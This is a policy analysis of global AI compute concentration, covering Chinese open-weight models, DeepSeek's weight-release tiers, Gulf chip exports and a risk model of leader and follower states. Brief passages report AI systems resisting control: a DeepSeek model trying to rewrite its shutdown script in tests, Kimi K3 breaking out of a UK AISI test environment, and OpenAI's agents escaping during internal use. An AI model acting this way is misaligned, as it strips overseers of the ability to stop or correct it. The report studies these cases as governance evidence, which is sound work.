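Free weights help a little-known company find customers abroad. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, and told Reuters that it uses only open-source Chinese models and that approved American providers run them and keep its data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A Chinese company that offered only an online service would struggle to win a customer with that policy. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, were all Chinese, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Weighs 'Name And Shame' Plan For US Firms*.

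Beijing also has strategic reasons to favour publication. Kendra Schaefer told the Trivium China Podcast that open weights have become a geopolitical position for China, and about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face are now based on Chinese ones. American officials see this as a threat because companies that build on Chinese models may come to depend on them.

DeepSeek also argues that open models have safety benefits because outsiders can check how they behave, defenders can run them on their own systems, and programmers can use them to build new safety tools. This argument is persuasive for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills, but weaker for biology, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous helps an attacker more than it helps a hospital.

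American companies that keep their weights closed can charge for every use and keep their filters in place, so it's hard to tell how much each of these benefits motivates them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks their safety concerns are mostly sincere. But he also told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, and he doesn't want governments to let them form a "safety cartel". In July, Axios reported that both companies had warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open models.

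The American government also wants open models, provided they are American, and encourages them in its AI Action Plan. Nvidia has its own reason to encourage them, since running them requires chips.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will release model weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, DeepSeek will approve a model's online service and its downloadable weights separately. It will assess four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each model gets a separate tier for each danger, because a model that is mediocre overall could still lead the world at hacking.

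| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but behind the leading closed ones | An analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

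DeepSeek will also test every candidate for publication without the filters that protect its online service. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek promises that the people who evaluate a model will be independent of those who manage its release.

This is essentially a safety framework, and it appeared after the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F for lacking one. Like most American frameworks, it leaves the important decisions to the company. The red lines rest on expert judgement instead of numbers. DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for a top-tier model, but it does promise to explain in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it released the model.

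Comparing models with the best open one creates a further problem, because if every publisher does this, the least careful one sets the limit for all of them. If a rival published a model that was past one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one as L1 without analysing it against those lines. The extra harm might be small, since anyone could already download the rival's model, and OpenAI reasoned in a similar way about gpt-oss.

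The strictest tier may not apply for some time. V4 Pro was months behind the closed American models in hacking, so it would not have reached L3. GLM-5.2 would probably have counted as L2 in hacking, because CAISI considered it the strongest open model for hacking when it was released.

Z.ai is working on a different scheme with Concordia AI, according to Delo. It would sort models into green ones that are safe to publish in full, yellow ones for staged release and vetted researchers, and red ones that stay unpublished until a review is complete.

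### Signs of official limits in China

In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he asked for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the first line alone. Officials want both, and Webster thinks they haven't decided how to balance them. He believes the government already has the power to limit open releases, so its restraint suggests that it doesn't yet consider the risk serious enough to use it.

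However, China's commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a July Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence, and people at the meetings said the limits might cover only future models. Officials from the CAC and the economic planning agency have separately visited laboratories to discuss limiting releases.

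The export rules that the ministry proposed in October go further and could restrict the overseas use of models that officials deem "world-leading". But they exempt access through a website or a programming interface, so the burden falls mainly on companies that publish weights or license them abroad. That is the right distinction for safety, because a model on the company's own servers keeps its filters. The limits don't look severe so far. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with state television, quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*.

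In July Webster suggested watching for two signs of a crackdown: companies keeping their best models closed after publishing earlier ones, and companies publishing open models with limits the government required. By November, developments resembling both had occurred. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the export proposal.

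The link is plausible but unproven. Alibaba had already kept a flagship model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, and companies had their own reasons to be cautious. Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI test environment, though it didn't attack other companies. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber and biological abilities would soon reach the point where "it's actually possible to do harm".

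If a developer removes material about attacks from a model's training data, the model will still be bad at hacking after a user strips out its refusals. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that this approach balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate the risk. A capable attacker could retrain the model on the missing material, though that takes more skill than downloading a copy with the refusals already removed.

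Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's calculation about open releases. If she's right, the government may impose strict limits only after a published model has done serious damage, when nobody can recall it.

### Washington's response

The Trump administration has mostly tried to discourage Americans from using Chinese models. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times. It was unclear whether the idea would become a formal proposal. Two House committee chairmen are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI and have sought information from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which built a coding model on a version of Kimi.

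In 2025 the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would block Americans from using their technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By July 2026 officials were exploring cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases instead of a ban.

Disclosure may reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 to attack a power company won't disclose using it. Even an Entity List ban would leave the weights available to everyone outside the United States.

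### Governance or market position

American and Chinese companies differ in whether they publish their best models, and market position explains this more than governance does. Both governments allow and encourage open releases, so no law explains the difference. American companies at the frontier can charge high prices for closed models, while companies that trail them have more to gain from giving weights away. The pattern also holds within each country. Meta published Llama while trying to catch up with OpenAI. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large businesses of their own, keep their top models closed, while Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs.

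A shortage of chips may give Chinese companies another reason to publish weights. Moonshot said that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to the limit, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by letting them run the model elsewhere. If so, American chip controls may encourage the open releases that American officials worry about.

The Chinese government's attitude also seems to depend on the country's technological position. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. The proposed export limits fit that pattern, since they came as Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones. The governance premise depends on what China would do with as much compute as the United States. If China caught up, it might well publish fewer of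 its best models.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst that a malicious user could do with it, while Z.ai reported no safety results for GLM-5.2. Market position doesn't explain this difference in company practice, because Z.ai could have run and published such tests whatever its place in the market. DeepSeek's new policy could narrow the difference.

But the American advantage depends on companies choosing to stay cautious. If Meta decided to publish a model that could attack a power company, no federal law would stop it, and California could only hold Meta to the company's own safety framework.

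## The Gulf states as hosts of frontier compute

The United States lets two Gulf monarchies, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, host large numbers of advanced AI chips. Of the allied states, they are the hardest to reconcile with the premise that US partners govern frontier AI more safely than states denied compute. Neither has a frontier developer or any publicly known government body that tests frontier models, and Washington's stated reasons for supplying the UAE are mainly defence, trade and investment.

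### Chips and megawatts

Companies usually describe the size of a data centre by the electricity it can draw. As a rough guide, Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, expects 14 megawatts (MW) to run about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or a little over 400 chips per megawatt.

The largest project is in the UAE. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus led by the Emirati AI company G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 is building the first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. At full load, the cluster would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do today, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage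 faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

| Project | Size | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | First 200 MW due by the end of the year |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | Planned, probably at several sites |
| Humain's cloud service | 14 MW, about 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips | Starting in the last quarter of 2026 |
| Humain's next Nvidia systems | 70 MW, about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips | From mid-2027, with 50 MW for an unnamed American client |
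| Oxagon, on the Saudi coast | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction |

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 86,000 chips at Humain's ratio of chips to power. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this part as almost finished, but The National wrote in late October that its progress was unclear.

Saudi Arabia's compute targets exceed its deliveries. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain wants 1.7 GW in 2027. The Nvidia order in the table would fill about 5% of that. Humain also runs chips from AMD and Qualcomm, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that the state's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of the company and that the oil company Saudi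 Aramco bought the other 49% in November.

Washington approved chip exports to the Gulf gradually. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences to install the equivalent of about 82,000 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, in the UAE. That month the Commerce Department also authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

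### Why the UAE no longer needs most licences

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further for the UAE. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets approved buyers receive advanced chips without a licence. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

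| Buyer in the UAE | Terms since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
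| Other companies | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

BIS gave its reasons at the start of the rule. The UAE is a defence partner that helped the United States in its war with Iran, the largest American trading partner in the region, and the source of more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. BIS also praised the country's controls on the trade in weapons and other sensitive goods. It didn't mention how the UAE governs AI models.

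*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the rule as a reward for dozens of Emirati airstrikes and hundreds of intercepted missiles. It also describes a possible conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that MGX later used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The White House denies any conflict of interest. These facts don't show that money bought the rule. BIS's published reasons would be enough to explain it even if the UAE had no AI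 safety policy.

### Conditions on the chips

The best-known conditions predate all of these approvals. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the companies signed a binding agreement that assured both governments they would comply with American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. "Responsible AI" could cover tests for dangerous capabilities, but the companies' public announcement didn't specify any.

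Under the plan for Stargate UAE, G42 would build the site and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that American companies would run the campus's data centres and sell American-managed cloud services from them. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, DataVolt, an infrastructure company working with Humain, will own and operate the Oxagon site. Its first big foreign customer, the cloud company Nebius, has signed only a preliminary agreement, for up to half of the 100 MW under construction.

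The July rule applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. A trading company that only handles the purchase doesn't have to be listed, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop buyers from passing chips on.

The November rule on renting compute to Chinese companies sets another limit. BIS had said in July that being on the approved list doesn't override its controls on how goods are used, and the November rule is one of those controls. So G42 would need American permission to give a Chinese company computing power above the threshold of about 750 H100 chips. Splitting the campus into several sites wouldn't avoid the limit because, as Morrison Foerster explains, BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked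 and share work.

Exporters do much of the checking. A supplier must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These duties are serious, but they rely on suppliers like Nvidia, which kept supplying Megaspeed for months after putting it on an internal block list.

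Nearly all of these conditions are meant to keep chips, or access to them, from China. BIS doesn't require anyone on the list to publish a safety framework, test a model for dangerous capabilities, report a loss of control or protect weights from spies. The main exception is a much older rule that requires a licence for goods that an exporter knows will help make chemical or biological weapons. That rule could cover a deliberate weapons programme but not a careless developer.

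BIS also loosened some controls directly relevant to mass-casualty weapons by removing the UAE from the country groups it uses to restrict chemical, biological and missile goods. Many of those goods still need authorisation, but more licence exemptions are now available. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which would give it fewer chances to attach safety conditions or ask what a buyer is doing.

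In November BIS also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of some models, a control it had never enforced. The United States therefore has a detailed system for deciding which chips may go to Abu Dhabi but no standing rule about which models may run on them. BIS could still restrict a particular model, as it did with Fable 5.

### The Gulf states against the six criteria

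| Criterion | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | AI charter of non-binding principles | Non-binding ethics principles |
| Government knowledge | No known testing body for frontier models | The same |
| Power to stop a model | Informal, through the ruling family's control of G42 | Informal, through state ownership of Humain |
| Security of weights | G42's own safety framework | No known public standard at Humain |
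| Control over release | No known legal limit on publishing weights | The same |
| Durability | Rulers can change policy by decree | The same |

Both countries have data-protection laws, and Saudi Arabia generally requires companies to report a serious breach of personal data within 72 hours. Like the European rule, this would reveal the theft of a model only if the same breach happened to expose personal data. No Gulf state was among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, although Kenya and Singapore were, so size and wealth don't explain the absence.

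Gulf governments' informal power over AI is much stronger than their laws. A government that owns the AI company and plans the electricity supply can shut down a data centre within hours, and could do so to an American tenant whatever the contract said. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would let some data centres operate under a foreign state's law. This would make it easier for American rules to apply there and harder for Saudi officials to intervene lawfully.

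The people who would have to stop a dangerous project also control the companies that would run it. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, advises the UAE president on national security and chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. He also chairs the fund that owns most of it and the board of the Saudi data and AI authority. An official at that authority who wanted to suspend a Humain model would be acting against a company that his own chairman leads.

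The Gulf's best evidence of careful governance is the safety framework that G42 published, as it had promised at the Seoul AI summit. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous biological and hacking abilities. SaferAI, which helped write it, ranked it third of twelve companies' frameworks, none of them Saudi. The framework covers G42's own models and doesn't give G42 the right to inspect a model that OpenAI trains at Stargate UAE.

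Suppose a developer in the Gulf finds that its unreleased model can attack a power company without human help. If the developer is OpenAI, California's law still applies, and the state should receive a summary of the new risk within three months. If it is G42, the company's framework should lead it to add protections, but nobody outside the company could force it to. If it is Humain, no known rule requires it to tell anyone. The same would be true of an Emirati ministry that made the discovery on its own chips, and the ministry would have an additional reason for secrecy if it wanted to use the model.

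### The case for supplying the Gulf

The best argument for supplying the Gulf is that American operators remain subject to American rules there. OpenAI is still bound by its duties in California and its promises to the White House when it rents a building in Abu Dhabi, and Washington can order it to withdraw a model from there as easily as from Texas. If most of the chips in the Gulf belong to companies like OpenAI, the Gulf adds computing power to the American system without adding an unregulated developer. Reuters reported before the May 2025 agreement that a draft would have allowed 500,000 advanced chips a year into the UAE, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

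This argument applies to the American companies on BIS's list, but not to the government agencies that can now buy chips directly or to G42's own cloud. It is also weaker in Saudi Arabia, where Humain and DataVolt will run much of the infrastructure.

Hosting also adds capacity that American companies might struggle to build at home. Projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting for grid connections in the United States, according to The National, while state-backed companies in the UAE plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. Extra compute could lengthen the American lead over China. Amodei wants developers to use that lead to work on safety, but they may instead use it to build stronger models sooner.

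Another argument for selling chips to the Gulf, that it would otherwise turn to China, is not very convincing for now. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and China's own developers are short of chips, so every Huawei chip sold to Abu Dhabi would be one that Alibaba or DeepSeek couldn't use. But the United States did get a real concession in return for its chips, because the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

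The threat is more convincing for models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when Washington cuts off access to American AI, other governments look for alternatives, and Chinese open models are the easiest to get. They cite K2-Think, an Emirati reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. But Emirati researchers released K2-Think in September 2025, four months after the American and Emirati governments announced their AI partnership, so American refusal can't be the whole explanation. Free weights are useful to a small developer whether or not it can buy Nvidia chips.

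K2-Think probably doesn't breach any condition on the chips either, because downloading Qwen sends no technology to China. It matters for safety because its Emirati developers built it from Qwen, whose maker has published few tests for dangerous abilities. Unless the Emirati developers run such tests themselves, neither country's developers will have checked K2-Think for those abilities.

### Power without courts or a press

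Concentrating compute in the Gulf gives more of it to governments with few checks on their power. Neither country has a free press, an elected legislature with power over the ruler, or courts that can reliably overrule him. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped an Emirati hacking programme spy on activists and journalists. With AI agents, a government could do much of that work without recruiting foreign specialists. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces and security agencies get chips without a licence, and BIS has published no limits on using them for surveillance at home.

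Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark fears that AI from authoritarian nations will reflect their politics. If that is a reason to keep chips from China, it is also a reason for care in the Gulf. The UAE is less able than China to use AI to entrench its power beyond its borders, because it has far fewer people and, so far, no frontier model of its own. That is a good reason to worry less about the UAE, but it depends on the country's size and weakens as the campus grows.

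The same governments could also threaten the security of the American models they host. RAND's warning about intelligence services that use state power at home applies to the Gulf too. The company building Stargate UAE answers to the country's national security adviser, so OpenAI would have to protect its weights from its host as well as from Chinese hackers. That would require something close to RAND's fourth or fifth security level.

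### Data centres in a war

In March 2026, the month after the war with Iran began, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon was still reporting disrupted cloud services in the region in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of where it was supposedly being built. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

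According to Reuters' sources, Emirati officials now want to spread the 5 GW campus across the country, put some facilities underground and add air defences. G42 says work is progressing as planned. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that data centres across the region could be targets if fighting resumed.

These missile attacks mostly affect how reliable the compute is, since destroying a data centre doesn't release a dangerous model. They can also make theft easier, because staff who evacuate a damaged site or move equipment in a hurry may leave model weights exposed. Dispersing compute across more sites also increases the risk of theft, because it means more copies of a model, more staff with access and more network connections to defend. RAND's strictest security level would keep weights on an isolated network, which is hard to do while running one model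 across several locations. Burying a site helps protect it from both missiles and intruders.

The Emirati plan also mixes civilian and military computing. Two sources told Reuters that officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. If the same network serves the armed forces and American companies' customers, Iran has a stronger reason to attack it, and an American developer may find it harder to learn what its models are used for.

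### What the Gulf does to the premise

The UAE moved into the favoured group after it fought alongside the United States, and Saudi Arabia receives chips under licence because it has money, energy and good relations with Washington. Neither had to show that it could govern a frontier model, so allied status is a poor guide to safe governance. China does better than either Gulf state on several of the six criteria. It reviews public AI services before launch, requires companies to report serious network incidents within hours, and has institutes that test models for catastrophic risks.

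A supporter of the compute-concentration argument can reply that the premise is about American developers, wherever their chips are. That claim is defensible, and the Gulf evidence fits it better than the original one. It supports sending chips to OpenAI or Microsoft, provided those companies control the site and can protect their weights from the host government, but it no longer supports sending them to Emirati ministries, G42 or Humain.

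BIS could make independent testing, incident reports and a security audit conditions of its approvals without waiting for Congress. If G42 hasn't become an American company by 6 April 2027, it must apply to keep its licence-free access, and BIS could set those conditions then. The Wall Street Journal reports that G42 plans to become an American company, with mostly American investors. It would then not need to apply, and no federal law would require it to meet those conditions either. After April 2027, BIS could stop new deliveries to G42, but recovering chips that had already arrived would be much harder.

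## Whether better governance in the leading states lowers total risk

Even if the allied states govern frontier AI better than China does, giving them more of the compute may not lower catastrophic risk, because extra compute can also make a catastrophe in those states more likely. Concentrating compute lowers total risk only if that increase is smaller than the reduction in risk from China having less.

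### A simple model

Let *a* be the chance that developers in the leading states cause a catastrophe in a given year, and *b* the same chance for the follower. Concentrating compute raises the leader's chance by a share *s*, because its developers build stronger models and run more copies of them. Exclusion cuts the follower's chance by a share *d*. When the chances are small, total risk is roughly their sum, so concentration changes it by

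a × s − b × d

Concentration therefore lowers total risk only if b × d exceeds a × s. The invented figures below use s = 0.5 and d = 0.3 in both cases.

| | Leader's yearly risk | Follower's yearly risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, before | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Case 1, after | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Case 2, before | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Case 2, after | 2.25% | 1.05% | 3.3% |

Concentration lowers risk by 0.1 points in case 1 and raises it by 0.3 points in case 2. With these values of s and d, the follower has to be more than 1.67 times as dangerous as the leader for concentration to lower risk, so a small advantage in governance isn't enough.

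### How large the two effects might be

The two effects come partly from the same chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. Suppose the United States has 9 units and China has 1, and export controls move 0.3 units from China to American companies. China loses 30% of its compute, but the United States gains only about 3%. If risk rises in proportion to compute, s is about 0.03, and total risk in case 2 falls by 0.4 points instead of rising by 0.3.

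An s of 0.5 is plausible only if concentration also means a large build-up of compute in allied states, as in Abu Dhabi, or if being ahead makes American developers more careless. Keeping chips from China is therefore easier to defend than supplying many more to allied states.

Evidence about d is recent and thin. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has missed its expected November release. The new American rule on rented compute could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. These delays can't be converted directly into a value for d, but they suggest d is well above zero for the companies that depend most on foreign data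 centres.

The effect may fade. In *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen called the chip rules and the crackdown on distillation together a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expected the pressure to speed up the adoption of Chinese chips. If d is 0.3 for two years and 0 for the next three, it averages 0.12. In case 1, concentration would then raise risk by an average of 0.26 points a year, assuming s stayed at 0.5. The first two years could still matter most if developers reach critical capabilities in that time, before learning to control them.

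### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the two sides' risks as separate, but Chinese developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow them so closely. A stronger American model therefore raises b as well as a.

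Extra compute can also reduce risk. Parrack argues that with nine times as much compute, the United States could field several AI defenders for every AI attacker China deployed. That could make s negative for cyberattacks, though the extra compute would help less against a pathogen.

A single value of a also hides the difference between careful and careless American companies, which export controls treat alike. It leaves out the danger that an allied government will misuse its own compute, and the possibility that denying a state compute will provoke it. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

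### Comparing states at different capability levels

Any estimate of a and b made today compares developers whose models differ in capability. In late November 2026 the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If Chinese models trail by six to nine months, they should match the American models involved in the break-ins of April to July 2026 between October 2026 and April 2027. Chinese companies and regulators are only beginning to deal with models as capable as those American companies failed to contain.

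For another invented example, suppose frontier models would carry a 5% yearly risk without precautions, and models some months behind them 2%. American precautions remove 80% of the risk and Chinese precautions 25%, so a is 1% and b is 1.5%. With s and d as before, concentration raises total risk by 0.05 points even though the United States governs far better, because China's weaker models leave less risk for exclusion to remove.

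Supporters of export controls can reply that this assumes China would stay behind without them. If China would otherwise reach the frontier, its risk would be 3.75% and the total 4.75%. If the controls keep China where it is, the total is 3%, even after the leader's risk rises by half. Keeping China behind would still help slightly if American precautions also removed only 25% of the risk, since the total would be about 7.1% with controls and 7.5% without them. This is the strongest argument that a badly governed rival at the frontier is worse than a careless leader alone.

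But in that last example the two countries govern equally badly, so the benefit comes from having fewer states at the frontier. If China were the leader, the same calculation would favour keeping chips from the United States. Deciding which state should lead still requires the governance premise.

Anthropic gives a more specific reason to fear a Chinese lead. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws, and could have used it against American infrastructure. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, and Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. The formula leaves out who gets a capability first, which matters a great deal for hacking. Bauschard challenges the broader claim about Chinese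 domination, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

The case for exclusion also weakens if China's precautions improve as its models do. If those precautions removed 60% of the risk at the frontier, China's risk there would be 2%, and total risk would be 3% with or without controls. There are signs of improvement. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model with independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Chinese officials have also announced plans for legislation covering AI from development to use.

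It would be fairer to compare Chinese companies today with American companies at the time their models were about as capable as Chinese models are now. The American advantage looks smaller that way, but it remains. Anthropic had ASL-3 protections in force by May 2025, when its models were weaker than today's best Chinese ones. No Chinese developer has published an equivalent standard for protecting its weights.

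Nobody can safely settle the question by giving China equal compute and watching what happens. Washington can relax its controls later, but it can't easily recover chips it has let China buy. That is a reason to keep the controls while evidence accumulates, though they also have a lasting downside if they push China to build a chip industry that Washington can't influence.

### Whether a lead gets spent on safety

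The argument for concentrating compute is considerably stronger if the leader uses its advantage to slow down, because that lowers *a*. Amodei believes the United States could do this without losing its lead, provided companies coordinate.

Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. She thinks American fears rest on much more than the gap between models, so widening that gap won't remove them. She also writes that numbers are useful but don't drive decisions. People point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's, though extra power yields little compute without advanced chips. They also point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, though 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

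American politics in 2026 mostly supports her. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a similar lead leaves some room to slow down. Anthropic also describes the competition as a contest with no finish line, which gives a government no obvious moment to start using its lead to slow down.

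The argument also predates the present gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Companies have an interest in making any lead look too small.

By late November the gap had probably widened. Tom's Hardware reported that it might grow to as much as nine months, up from an estimated three to six months in September. Congress passed no frontier law in that time, and the White House Accord committed developers to checks but not to a slower pace. OpenAI's pauses were prompted by its own agents' behaviour, but the company stopped work for weeks without losing its lead over China. That makes it harder to argue that the United States would lose its lead by pausing.

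Scott Alexander, an American blogger, has a good reply to the worry that safety rules will use up America's lead over China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the dangerous-capability tests in bills like California's would cost a company about $25 million, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Staff at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for rules that safety advocates might seek next, such as outside audits and chip location checks. With these added costs, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would instead be about 9.8 times its size.

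According to a calculation he cites from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage, cutting the American compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. He also thinks safety rules might widen the lead, because they push companies to secure their model weights against spies.

These figures are strong evidence against politicians' claim that testing and reporting rules must wait until America is further ahead. They also weaken the compute-concentration argument. If such rules cost 1–2%, a state doesn't need a big lead to adopt them, so concentrating compute does little to make them possible. A big lead matters for the more demanding precaution Amodei has in mind, which is building stronger models more slowly.

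Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack thinks this may slow the developer little overall, because incidents and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But he warns that theft of American model weights could erase the lead.

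ChinaTalk considers an option with smaller drawbacks, in which American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would help against misuse by the public but do much less about loss of control, because companies would keep using the models internally, and OpenAI's agents escaped during internal use.

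Qian's point is about what the United States will choose to do, and all these estimates concern only what it could do. Making precautions less burdensome doesn't guarantee that it will take them. A law requiring developers to use part of the lead for safety would be better evidence that it will than the lead itself.

### What a chip shortage does to Chinese safety work

A compute shortage could make an excluded state's developers less careful, because they have fewer chips for safety tests and more reason to hurry. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep theirs in-house for months. A shortage may also encourage developers in excluded states to publish weights, although Alibaba was doing so in 2025 despite having substantial cloud capacity, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling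 to run them*.

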